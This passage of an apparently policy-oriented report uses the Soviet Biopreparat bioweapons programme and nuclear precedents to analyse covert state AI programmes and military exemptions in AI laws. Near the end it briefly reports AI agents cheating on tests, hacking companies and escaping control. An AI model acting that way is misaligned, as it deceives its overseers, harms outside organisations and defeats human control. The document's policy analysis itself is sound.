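Pasechnik had run one of the laboratories, so he could explain the purpose of the work, which no photograph could show. According to Smithson, he also overturned a common belief in London and Washington that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones. That belief helps to explain the delay, because it had given officials a reason to interpret each ambiguous sign as innocent.

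One witness can be wrong or lying, so the two governments still had to test his account. They also had to decide what to do about it while the Soviet bloc was falling apart.

### A private protest

President Bush did not mention biological weapons when he met Gorbachev at Malta in early December 1989, about five weeks after the defection. The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990 and asked for no publicity. Leitenberg argues that both governments held back because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev, who was then dealing with German reunification, the Baltic independence movements and a failing economy.

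Soviet officials had been preparing for this. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, reproduces papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. Defence minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict every earlier Soviet denial. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the proposal the next day.

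The day after the ambassadors' visit, Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the defence industry for the Politburo, sent Gorbachev a selective account of the programme. That week the American secretary of state, James Baker, handed his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper on the subject during a car ride to a monastery. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true but would check. Bush and Gorbachev discussed the programme privately at Camp David in June. On 1 August Shevardnadze gave Baker the formal answer, "We have no biological weapons," which officials had drafted in Zaikov's office.

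It is unclear how much Gorbachev knew before May 1990. Hoffman leaves his earlier role open, but Smithson, relying on a later defector's memoir, writes that Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar five-year plan in 1987. The Katayev papers also show that the Politburo was discussing biological weapons by November 1986, because officials expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors soon. The Politburo set a timetable for destroying stockpiles and filling lines, but the Defence Ministry and Biopreparat repeatedly extended it, and advanced research went on. The prospect of inspectors therefore mainly affected the evidence that would have been easiest to find.

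### The visits of January 1991

British and American experts first visited Biopreparat in January 1991, after months of negotiation. The hosts had scrubbed the sites, removed the incriminating equipment they could move, and had their staff memorise cover stories. According to Smithson, Gorbachev had also ordered that development and production resume after the visitors left.

On these and later visits, the visitors still found chambers for testing explosive dispersal and airborne particles, unusual milling machines, buildings protected by earth banks, and far more biological containment than the stated research required. Staff told them about work with smallpox. The visitors concluded that their hosts were misrepresenting the research on plague, and they left more suspicious than when they arrived.

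None of this was proof. Each item had some possible defensive use, and the Soviet government kept denying everything. The visits did corroborate Pasechnik's account, but they could do so only because he had told his debriefers where the institutes were and what went on in them.

United Nations inspectors in Iraq had more success at similar sites. From 1991 they inspected factories that the Iraqi government said made animal feed protein and pesticide, and in 1995 their evidence forced it to admit producing biological agents. Smithson argues that this disproves the common view that biological inspections cannot work. It does show that inspections can succeed even when the equipment is dual-use. But Iraq had just lost a war and had to accept repeated inspections for years, which no one could have imposed on the Soviet Union.

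### Yeltsin's admission and Alibek's account

Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and believed the KGB and the army had lied to him about the deaths. As president of Russia, he told Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were true. In April he issued a decree committing Russia to the BWC, and in May he repeated the admission in a newspaper interview. Leitenberg thinks American pressure forced the disclosure. In September a Russian deputy foreign minister said the country had broken the treaty and run an offensive programme from 1946 until March 1992.

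That put the violation on the public record, but Yeltsin had little control over the people who had committed it. He put a general from the chemical weapons programme in charge of the commission meant to oversee disarmament, and promised to dismiss several senior officers but never did. In Russia's BWC declaration that year, officials claimed that the Soviet programme had never achieved anything of military significance.

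Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected to the United States that autumn. Pasechnik had run a single institute, but Alibek knew the production plants, the plans for wartime output and much of the military doctrine. His first American debriefers were more interested in counting weapons than in the new pathogens. When he described engineering microbes to resist known medicines, an Army scientist dismissed it as "sheer fantasy". The debriefers started to believe him after a veteran of the old American weapons programme joined them. Another defector, Serguei Popov, who had created some of these organisms, waited eight years for American intelligence to question him.

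The scepticism was partly justified. The CIA and the Pentagon concluded that Alibek exaggerated how much agent the Soviet Union could make. His book also describes biological warheads for the SS-18 intercontinental missile, which Leitenberg and Zilinskas say were never completed or tested. He was closer to the truth about the capacity of the plants. An American team that reached Stepnogorsk in 1995 found a factory able to make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days.

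### Why the trilateral visits stalled

In September 1992, after another defector came from Pasechnik's old institute, American and British officials pressed Russia into an agreement in Moscow. The three governments promised reciprocal visits, and Russia promised access to its military sites.

Between 1991 and 1994 Western experts visited seven sites: four Biopreparat research institutes, two of its chemical plants, and a veterinary institute of the Agriculture Ministry. None belonged to the Defence Ministry. Russian negotiators wanted agreed definitions, procedures and what they called rules of the road before they would open any military site. They also demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas. The military overruled concessions that Russian diplomats had already made, and by 1996 Yeltsin was telling President Clinton not to raise the matter again.

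Leitenberg thinks Russia made its demands to kill the process, which seems right given how they worked out. But asking for reciprocity was not unreasonable. A Soviet team had begun touring American sites in December 1991, and Moscow could hardly accept foreign inspectors at its bases if Washington refused them at its own. Britain had opposed reciprocity as early as 1990, presumably because it would give the side with something to hide a way to bargain. Smithson partly blames London and Washington for never applying enough political or economic pressure.

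### What Moscow believed about Washington

Until 1969, Soviet fears of an American biological weapons programme were correct. Zilinskas relates that the secret 1967 decree Raymond Garthoff searched for reviewed the evidence of an extensive American chemical and biological warfare effort and called for matching Soviet preparations. The United States had tested live pathogens over the Pacific in the 1960s, and Moscow knew of the tests.

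After Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, the US government invited senior Soviet officials to see its former weapons centres, but they were dismissive. The KGB told Biopreparat's staff that the Americans were still working on biological weapons, but it never offered any evidence. The Defence Ministry's scientists heard the same claim from their superiors.

American intelligence had helped plant this idea. From 1964 the FBI and the Army ran a deception called Operation Shocker, which passed misleading papers on chemical weapons to Moscow, including some on botulinum toxin. Agents such as Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans, also supplied false information on biological weapons. After November 1969 the deceivers also claimed that the United States was keeping a covert offensive programme. In mid-1971 the FBI described the operation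 to State Department officials. One of them alerted the National Security Council, and the government shut the operation down. It is unclear whether anyone told Moscow the truth.

The deception ran through the same years in which Soviet leaders decided to build the second-generation programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call it "a horrendous mistake" that may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief. Leitenberg also reports evidence against a larger role. The operation does not appear in any available Politburo document or in any account of the scientists' memorandum of 1971, and none of his informants had heard of it. However, the papers on the decision itself are still secret, which weakens this evidence. The most one can say is that the deception gave Soviet planners another reason to build the programme, when they already had several.

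It is also hard to distinguish what Soviet officials believed from what they found useful to say. The Soviet Union had accused the United States of biological attacks since 1949, and Central Committee documents from 1953 show that its officials knew the Korean War charges were false. But in 1990 Zaikov told Gorbachev in a private memorandum that the Americans had a programme too, and Gorbachev repeated the claim to his American counterparts. Gorbachev could not check it independently because the KGB and the Defence Ministry controlled the information he received.

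### The American projects of 2001 and the failed protocol

In September 2001 Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* that the United States had been running secret biological defence projects. The CIA had built and tested a model, without a fuse, of a Soviet germ bomblet. Pentagon specialists had assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercially available parts, to see whether terrorists could do the same. Both projects used harmless substitutes in their tests. The Pentagon had also drawn up plans to make a modified form of anthrax like one that Russian scientists had created.

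American officials said that all three projects were defensive and therefore lawful. Critics objected chiefly to the bomblet. Article I allows protective work with germs, but its ban on equipment for using them "for hostile purposes" has no separate exception for defensive copies. The government answered that a model built to study a threat has no hostile purpose. That reading of the text is defensible, and nothing in the reporting suggests a programme remotely like Biopreparat. But the Soviet institutes had also told their own trusted staff that their work was defensive, and a Russian analyst who learned of an undeclared germ factory in Nevada could not have told from outside whether the American claim was any truer.

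The disclosures came weeks after the United States had abandoned efforts to add verification to the BWC. Government experts had studied possible methods from 1991 to 1994, and from 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant facilities and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose defence and commercial secrets. Officials told the *Times* reporters that protecting the secret projects was also a significant reason. Leitenberg holds that the decision destroyed any chance of verification under the treaty. The American objection had some merit, because the visits to Biopreparat had produced suspicion rather than proof, even with a defector's guidance. Still, that was more than the treaty alone had produced in its first fifteen years, and the BWC has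 no formal verification system today.

The two governments still accuse each other. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Russia's Defence Ministry pointed to newly declassified American papers as further evidence of military work at US-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The ministry cited a map of laboratories that studied plague, anthrax and Ebola. Public health laboratories also study those diseases, so the map does not establish a weapons programme.

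The State Department (2025) assessed in its April compliance report that Russia maintains an offensive programme, having "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet effort, and is violating Articles I and II of the BWC. The public evidence is weaker than that conclusion. It consists mainly of incomplete Russian declarations and expensive renovations at the military virology institute in Sergiyev Posad, formerly Zagorsk, which foreigners have never inspected. Leitenberg and Zilinskas were less certain in 2012, when they wrote that Russia might be keeping parts of the programme but that the situation could also be better than people feared. The department may have secret evidence that settles the question. It held no talks with Russia about the violation in 2024.

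## Is Biopreparat the right precedent for AI?

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) is an early set of case studies for AI agreements. It covers nuclear safeguards, the START treaties on nuclear arsenals, the chemical weapons ban, arms export controls and the BWC. It treats Biopreparat as the most significant breach of the BWC and attributes the breach to the treaty's reliance on self-reporting and its lack of verification. Its main lesson for AI is that any agreement will need robust ways to detect violations.

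One could draw a stronger conclusion from the Soviet case, that governments will run secret AI programmes whatever their companies promise. The argument would go like this:

1. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while a treaty banned it.
2. The programme stayed secret because its work looked civilian and nobody could inspect it.
3. A government could hide frontier AI work in the same way.
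4. That work would be worth at least as much to a government as biological weapons were to Moscow.
5. Governments under an AI limit would be in the position that Moscow was in under the BWC.
6. So each government should expect the other to run a covert AI programme.

The historical claims hold up well, though they leave out how much the Soviet police state helped keep the programme secret. The legal comparison is the weakest step, because a limit on companies would not prohibit a government's AI programme in the way the Biological Weapons Convention prohibited Moscow's weapons programme.

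### A breach and an exemption

Biopreparat's weapons work breached the Biological Weapons Convention, which bound the Soviet state, but a state AI programme would not breach an agreement that bound only commercial companies. Someone who trusted Washington and Beijing to keep every treaty they signed could still expect both to build exempt programmes, because that only assumes they will do lawful military research, as large states do all the time.

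Zilinskas writes that the Soviet biological weapons programme was classified even more highly than the nuclear programme because international law was about to forbid it. A ministry whose AI programme was exempt from the agreement would not have that reason to hide the programme's existence, and might want to advertise it as a deterrent. It would still have ordinary military reasons to conceal what its models could do.

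The exemption also complicates the lesson about verification. Donald Mahley, the American ambassador who dealt with the failed BWC protocol in 2001, objected that a cheat could still hide work in "legitimately undeclared facilities" (quoted by Wasil and colleagues). Every military data centre would be such a facility under an AI limit that applied only to companies.

### Hiding a laboratory and hiding a data centre

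In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) identify two factors that make some technologies harder than others to control by treaty. The first is how difficult it is to distinguish military from civilian uses, and the second is how deeply the technology is built into military enterprises and the civilian economy. Inspectors need more access when the two uses look alike, and that access exposes more of the host's secrets when the technology is deeply integrated.

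Biology is hard to monitor because the same equipment can serve civilian and military purposes, and because inspections can expose unrelated commercial secrets. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, gives the example of a fermenter, which may make beer, vaccines or biological agents in a plant full of trade secrets. The article places frontier computing between biotechnology and technologies that are easier to monitor, because a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a large physical object.

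A big data centre would be easier to find than a weapons laboratory, which has few outward signs, as Smithson points out. But analysts who had pictures of the Stepnogorsk plant still could not tell what it made, and it would be about as hard to tell what a data centre was used for.

A state may also suspect that a rival's private companies are secretly doing weapons work. Zilinskas thinks General Smirnov probably told his colleagues that Washington had closed its Army laboratories but moved the weapons work into private companies and universities. This was false, but officers in Moscow would have found it hard to disprove. A similar claim about AI companies would be more believable today, since armed forces do buy from them.

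Biopreparat and a covert AI programme differ most in their inputs. The Soviet programme got most of what it needed at home, though according to Smithson the Ministry of Trade covertly bought some equipment and animals, and the KGB collected exotic pathogens. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, estimates that Biopreparat probably cost at least 1.5 billion roubles to create and run in its first fifteen years, a modest sum compared with nuclear weapons research. A ministry would leave a trail of expensive purchases if it bought its own AI chips, but not if it rented them from a cloud company.

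Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people, is also an extreme example of how many people can keep a secret. Smithson describes how the state kept them quiet. Many of the scientists lived in closed cities that appeared on no map. The KGB spied on them constantly, only a trusted handful could travel abroad, and no Soviet newspaper would have printed their story. Recruits thought it odd that they could not discuss their work with the laboratory next door, but did not dare break the rule.

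Few other governments have needed so many people. Smithson estimates that Iraq's programme employed about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians. Cross and Carus write in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025) that most biological weapons programmes had fewer than 100 staff.

AI researchers in the United States work under very different conditions. Some publicly signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which no Soviet microbiologist could have done. Still, a government might find a few hundred people willing to work in secret, and it would need fewer if it started with a company's finished model.

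Secrecy slows research by making it harder for scientists to learn from one another. Soviet biologists were also trying to catch up with Western colleagues who published freely, and their second-generation weapons were ready only as the state was collapsing. An exempt state AI programme might find it easier to overtake companies, because the commercial frontier would stop moving if companies stopped at a cap. But the programme would also have fewer new results to copy and would depend more on its own researchers.

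### What the secret work is worth

Cross and Carus argue that biological weapons have shown little military value. Japan is the only country known to have used them on a large scale, against China in the Second World War. Scientific advisers often promoted programmes with only vague ideas about their military use, and officials looked for a purpose later.

The Soviet Union broke a treaty and employed tens of thousands of people to develop biological weapons of doubtful value. Governments have a stronger motive to develop AI that can analyse intelligence, plan operations and break into networks. In this respect, the danger is greater than the comparison with Biopreparat suggests.

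The same difference makes the BWC a poor guide to what governments will agree to. Cross and Carus observe that states readily give up weapons that seem useless, especially when they gain diplomatic credit for it. In 1974 Fred Iklé told the Senate that the United States was losing no useful option, but a defence secretary could hardly say that about frontier AI.

Biopreparat is also a single case, and an unusual one. Cross and Carus count about two dozen countries with organised biological weapons programmes since 1900, never more than ten at once, and call the Soviet programme anomalous in its size and length. Biopreparat proves that a government can run such a programme in secret, but it is weak evidence of how often governments do. The low count also offers little reassurance about AI, since many states may have abstained because the weapons were useless to them, and the count can't include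 programmes that nobody found.

### Nuclear safeguards on civilian sites

The rules for nuclear power resemble a company-only limit more closely. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. It does not require them to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. All five have volunteered some or all of their civilian activities for safeguards anyway. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation says in *Voluntary Offer Agreement* that they did so because countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

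The United States signed its agreement in 1977, and it excludes facilities associated with activities of "direct national security significance". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, reported around 2012 that more than 265 of its licensed facilities had gone on the list of eligible sites and that the IAEA had selected four of them.

This arrangement was meant to answer complaints that the treaty discriminated against countries without nuclear weapons, as Hiroshima for Global Peace explains in *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024). Nobody regards it as a limit on American nuclear weapons. To limit their arsenals, Washington and Moscow negotiated separate treaties that bound the state, including the military. START I allowed short-notice inspections and let foreign inspectors stay at certain missile plants around the clock, according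 to Wasil and colleagues. Such treaties can fail too, and Russia halted inspections under the successor treaty, New START, in August 2022.

Civilian nuclear safeguards make it harder to divert material from a power station to a weapon, and it might be worth including similar safeguards in an AI agreement. But diversion would be more difficult to prevent with AI. An inspector can measure plutonium and notice that some is missing, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place.

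### India's separation plan

India has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and for decades it had little access to foreign nuclear technology. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to change that. Bush would ask Congress to amend American law and other supplier countries to make an exception. In return, India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards.

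India's Ministry of External Affairs (2006) set out the division in *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005*. India would place 14 of its 22 thermal power reactors in operation or under construction under safeguards by 2014, raising the safeguarded share of its thermal generating capacity from 19 to 65 per cent. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), eight of the 14 were additions to those already due for inspection.

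The other eight thermal reactors stayed outside, as did two fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. India also promised to shut down CIRUS, a research reactor, in 2010.

India decided which facilities were civilian, and the ministry called this "solely an Indian determination". A facility that did no strategic work could stay off the civilian list because it stood within a larger strategic site. India also kept the sole right to classify future reactors. The ministry explained that the weapons programme had grown out of research on nuclear power and was still embedded in it, so the two were hard to separate. Military AI is similarly hard to separate from civilian AI where it draws on commercial models.

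Critics argued that the deal would help India make more weapons. Chari, in *Parsing the Separation Plan*, calculated that some of the reactors left outside could produce about 280 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for more than 40 bombs. That figure is a theoretical maximum, not India's actual output. NTI pointed to a less direct effect. If India could run its power stations partly on fuel derived from imported uranium, it could devote more of its own plutonium to the military.

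Defenders replied that the deal was never meant to limit the arsenal. Outlook India ran the Indian government's statement to Parliament under the headline *No Capping of Our Strategic Programme*. The journalist Ramachandran thought India's negotiators could not have got better terms, and noted that the plan fell well short of what Washington had expected. Balachandran, an Indian analyst, suggested that extra plutonium might hardly matter. The country's power reactors had already run for more than 100 reactor-years and might have supplied enough, if India's weapons could use plutonium of that grade.

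Ten years later, India's civilian and military nuclear activities were still not clearly separated. Robertson and Carlson, in *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs* (2016), found that the plan had created a third category, civilian facilities without safeguards. They warned that some civilian facilities might add to India's stock of uninspected, weapons-usable material, even while operating under certain provisions of the safeguards agreement. They did not establish how much of this material went into weapons, so the critics' prediction remains plausible but unproven.

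A figure such as 65 per cent can mislead, because a bomb needs only a few kilograms of plutonium. Similarly, an AI limit could cover nearly all the chips in a country and still leave out enough for a large training run.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In the 1970s a group of civilian scientists restrained their own work while a military programme went ahead. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes an open letter that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and several colleagues published in July 1974. They asked for a voluntary pause on two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined together from different sources. One kind gave bacteria types of drug resistance that their species lacked, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy.

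The letter was a request to individual scientists and had no legal force. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause "universally observed". It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume work under strict guidelines.

The National Institutes of Health, which funded most of the American research, issued guidelines in July 1976. According to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025), the guidelines were compulsory for institutions that took the agency's money, and private companies followed them voluntarily. Legislators proposed legal controls, but none became law, and the guidelines did not bind Soviet military laboratories.

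The Asilomar organisers knew about the military problem and set it aside. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) recounts that David Baltimore opened the meeting by calling recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, then said the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. One working group wanted a treaty against making genetically altered microbes for any military purpose. The final statement said only that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available.

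The organisers' stated reason was that the BWC already dealt with weapons, according to a summary of a *Nature* article in South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). The summary adds that three Soviet scientists at the meeting hid their links to their country's weapons programme.

Moscow had already launched Ferment, a programme to develop weapons against people using genetic engineering. It is less clear how far the work had got. Smithson writes that the Soviet interagency council approved Igor Domaradskij's plan for genetically engineered pathogens in 1975, so most of the laboratory work probably came after the pause. Neither she nor Cobb shows that Soviet scientists carried out the postponed experiments while their Western colleagues waited. Soviet scientists did later engineer strains of tularaemia and glanders that resisted seven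 or eight antibiotics.

Seven months cannot have made much difference to a programme that took more than fifteen years to produce results. An AI pause lasting years would give an exempt programme much more time to catch up.

Governments later closed the gap on paper when the parties to the BWC agreed in 1980 that the treaty covered weapons made with recombinant DNA. The Soviet programme continued anyway, so removing the military exemption from an AI agreement would not be enough without also checking that the military complies.

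### Should governments amend the old treaties instead?

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) takes a different lesson from biological arms control. After researchers used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria, he responded that calls for an international agreement were premature. In his view, AI is not a weapon, and successful agreements need a shared sense of danger like the one that followed the Cuban missile crisis. He also thinks nobody understands AI well enough to set lasting thresholds. He would rather supplement existing treaties such as the BWC, and suggests that an AI treaty may never be necessary.

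The disagreement over training caps supports Lewis's point about thresholds. His approach would also avoid exempting states, because the BWC binds governments. He recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. An AI limit that bound only companies could be lopsided in the same way if one country did more of its advanced work in state programmes than others did.

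But the BWC already covers biological weapons that AI helps to design. Lewis acknowledges that verification is difficult and mentions that Russia assembled stockpiles, but he does not explain how an amended treaty would detect another Biopreparat. An amended BWC also would not apply to AI that plans air strikes or breaks into computer networks. The treaty also followed no biological crisis, which fits poorly with his claim about shared danger.

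### How far the Soviet case applies

Biopreparat is still good evidence about concealment. A state can run a huge programme behind a civilian front when only the programme's purpose separates it from lawful work, and outsiders may need an insider to learn that purpose. Both points apply to covert AI projects, whether or not those projects are lawful. The Soviet case cannot show how likely a government is to start a covert AI project, because it is a single extreme example and involved a technology much less useful than AI.

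India and the five nuclear-weapon states are better guides than Biopreparat to what happens under an exemption. Their military programmes continued openly beside the inspected civilian ones, and their governments had no need to deny it. Biopreparat would be the closer comparison if an AI agreement also bound defence ministries and intelligence agencies, because a government that wanted to exceed the limit would then have to hide the breach.

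## Which AI limits cover military and intelligence work, and which leave it out?

Europe, the United States and China already regulate AI, mostly through duties to disclose information, manage risks and protect users. None of the laws discussed here caps the size of a training run. They are still relevant to limits that bind only companies, because legislators who wanted a cap would probably start from existing definitions and exemptions.

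Under all of these rules, a defence ministry or intelligence agency could train a model of any size for its own use without the duties a company would have. The legal reason differs between texts.

| Instrument | Who has duties | Wording of the exemption | Would a model trained by a state agency fall under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024, amended 2026) | Public and private bodies that supply or use AI systems in the EU, and sellers of general-purpose models | Systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Not if a defence or intelligence agency kept it for its own work. A civilian agency's AI system could. |
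| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | States that join, for their public authorities. Each decides how to treat companies. | A party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to national security work. National defence is outside altogether. | Not for defence. For intelligence work, only if the state chose to include it. |
| California SB 53 (2025) | A "person" who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Catastrophic risk leaves out "lawful activity of the federal government" | Almost certainly not, for a federal agency |
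| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | A nongovernmental "person" who trains a model of that size | The definition of a person ends with "any other nongovernmental organization" | No |
| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Federal agencies, which must set up a testing scheme. Companies may volunteer. | None | The order creates no duty to test it |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Providers of generative AI services to the public in China | Bodies that "do not provide generative artificial intelligence services to the domestic public" | Only if the agency offered it to the public |

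### The European exclusions

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, can apply to public bodies as well as companies. A tax office that uses AI can fall under it, and so can the EU's own agencies, according to the preamble published by the Council of the EU. Whether an organisation falls outside the Act depends on the purpose of its work. *Article 2 Scope*, a copy of the provision as amended in 2026, shows that the military exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers a private contractor working for an army as well as the army itself.

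The scope of the Act's military exemption depends largely on the word "exclusively". A company that sells the same AI system to armies and hospitals must comply with the Act, but the Act doesn't restrict how the armies use it. If an army lends a military system to a relief operation, the Act applies to that system for the duration of the loan. A system built for civilians falls outside the Act when an army uses it for defence.

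These rules concern AI systems, meaning finished applications. Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties that begin when they place a model on the EU market. Another clause exempts research, testing and development before that point. So a ministry that trained a frontier model and never released it would have no duties under the model rules, even without the military exclusion. A company would also be exempt until it released its model.

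The text is less clear about contractors. The military exclusion mentions systems but not models, so one could argue that a company that trained a general-purpose model and sold it only to a defence ministry had still placed a model on the market. The ministry would reply that Article 2 also protects each member state's powers over national security, whoever does the work.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It simplified several duties and banned AI systems that produce intimate images of people without consent, but left the wording of the military exclusion unchanged.

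The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first ten signatories. Unlike a company-only limit, the convention applies first to governments. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Babická and Giacomin, 2024) explains that it binds public authorities and companies acting for them, and lets each party declare how it will deal with other private actors. Press reports said the United States, Britain, Japan and Israel had wanted to leave the private sector out entirely. Of the first ten signatories, only Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to companies.

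The treaty is aimed at public authorities, but Article 3 lets a party exclude activities that protect its national security, including an intelligence service's AI work, on the understanding that they respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. National defence is excluded for every party. The European Commission (2025) notes a further exclusion for research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exclusion alone would probably keep a training run outside the treaty.

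Babická and Giacomin do not list China among the non-European states that took part in the drafting. A state that did not take part can join only if it is invited and all the parties consent.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later tuning. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a report on each new frontier model it deploys and to tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

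The law's definitions don't include "person", so it is somewhat unclear whether an agency could be one. This hardly matters in practice for federal agencies, because a US state generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations without Congress's consent. The heavier duties would be a poor fit anyway, since an agency funded by Congress has no gross revenue in the ordinary sense.

SB 53 mentions the federal government only once, where its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from the government's lawful activity. The definition covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must help to make a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. If the Air Force lawfully used a company's model in an attack, the company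 would not have to include that harm in its assessment.

A defence contract does not exempt a company from SB 53's disclosure rules. A company that trained a model above the threshold under a secret defence contract would still be a frontier developer, and handing over the finished model would normally count as deployment, so it would have to publish a report. It could redact whatever it needed to for national security, provided it described the redactions as far as secrecy allowed and kept the full version for five years. The public might therefore learn very little from the report.

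New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of this. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does define a person, but only as an individual, business or other nongovernmental group, which leaves out every state, federal and foreign government body. The Act also exempts academic research at the state's universities and Empire AI, a research computing consortium that New York helps to fund.

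New York's law is a little stricter on companies. They have 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe one has occurred. A large developer also cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, which is about as close as either law comes to requiring a licence.

Both laws use the same 10²⁶ threshold as the opening case, so a model trained with less computation is not a frontier model under either, however capable it is.

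The laws' scope reflects their writers' concerns. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), by the sponsors of three state laws, describes AI laboratories racing to build more powerful systems, and AI agents that cheat on tests and hack companies. A legislature responding to those events would naturally write rules for companies. The rules may not survive, since a presidential order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

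### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to set up a secret process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

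The order requires agencies to examine other people's models and improve cyber defences. It does not require the NSA or the armed forces to test models they train themselves, or to tell anyone about them. The president addressed AI in the security services separately, in a June 2026 memorandum known as NSPM-11.

McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* warns that the voluntary scheme might develop into a standard that developers are expected to meet. The government also has other powers over developers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. Although these interventions only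 restricted who could use finished models, they show that the government can restrain a company quickly without a new law. There is no comparable way to restrain the government.

Only Congress could pass a statute that put duties on federal agencies as well as companies. American courts usually presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the government, so a federal bill would have to name the agencies to bind them. A bill that borrowed New York's definition would exempt the Pentagon. When Congressman Josh Gottheimer called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI" in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), he was reacting to company models that had escaped and hacked other organisations. He mentioned national security as an area that needed rules, but that does not amount to proposing rules for the agencies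 that work in it.

### China's rules

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 2023, contain no military exemption, but they cover only services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. Digital Watch's English translation, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, shows that companies, research institutes and other bodies are exempt if they develop or use the technology without offering it to the domestic public. The measures therefore don't cover an army laboratory, or a company that trains an enormous model and uses it only in-house.

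The measures also come from civilian ministries, but the People's Liberation Army answers to the Central Military Commission, a separate body that writes its own regulations, so a ministry would be unlikely to set limits on the army even if it wanted to.

Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments* describes a new Article 20 in the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, which promotes AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power.

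On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said that the country would speed up work on basic, comprehensive AI legislation. China still had no unified national AI law then, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that the legislation would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, and that safety standards would apply from development onwards. Such rules could apply to training runs that the 2023 measures do not cover.

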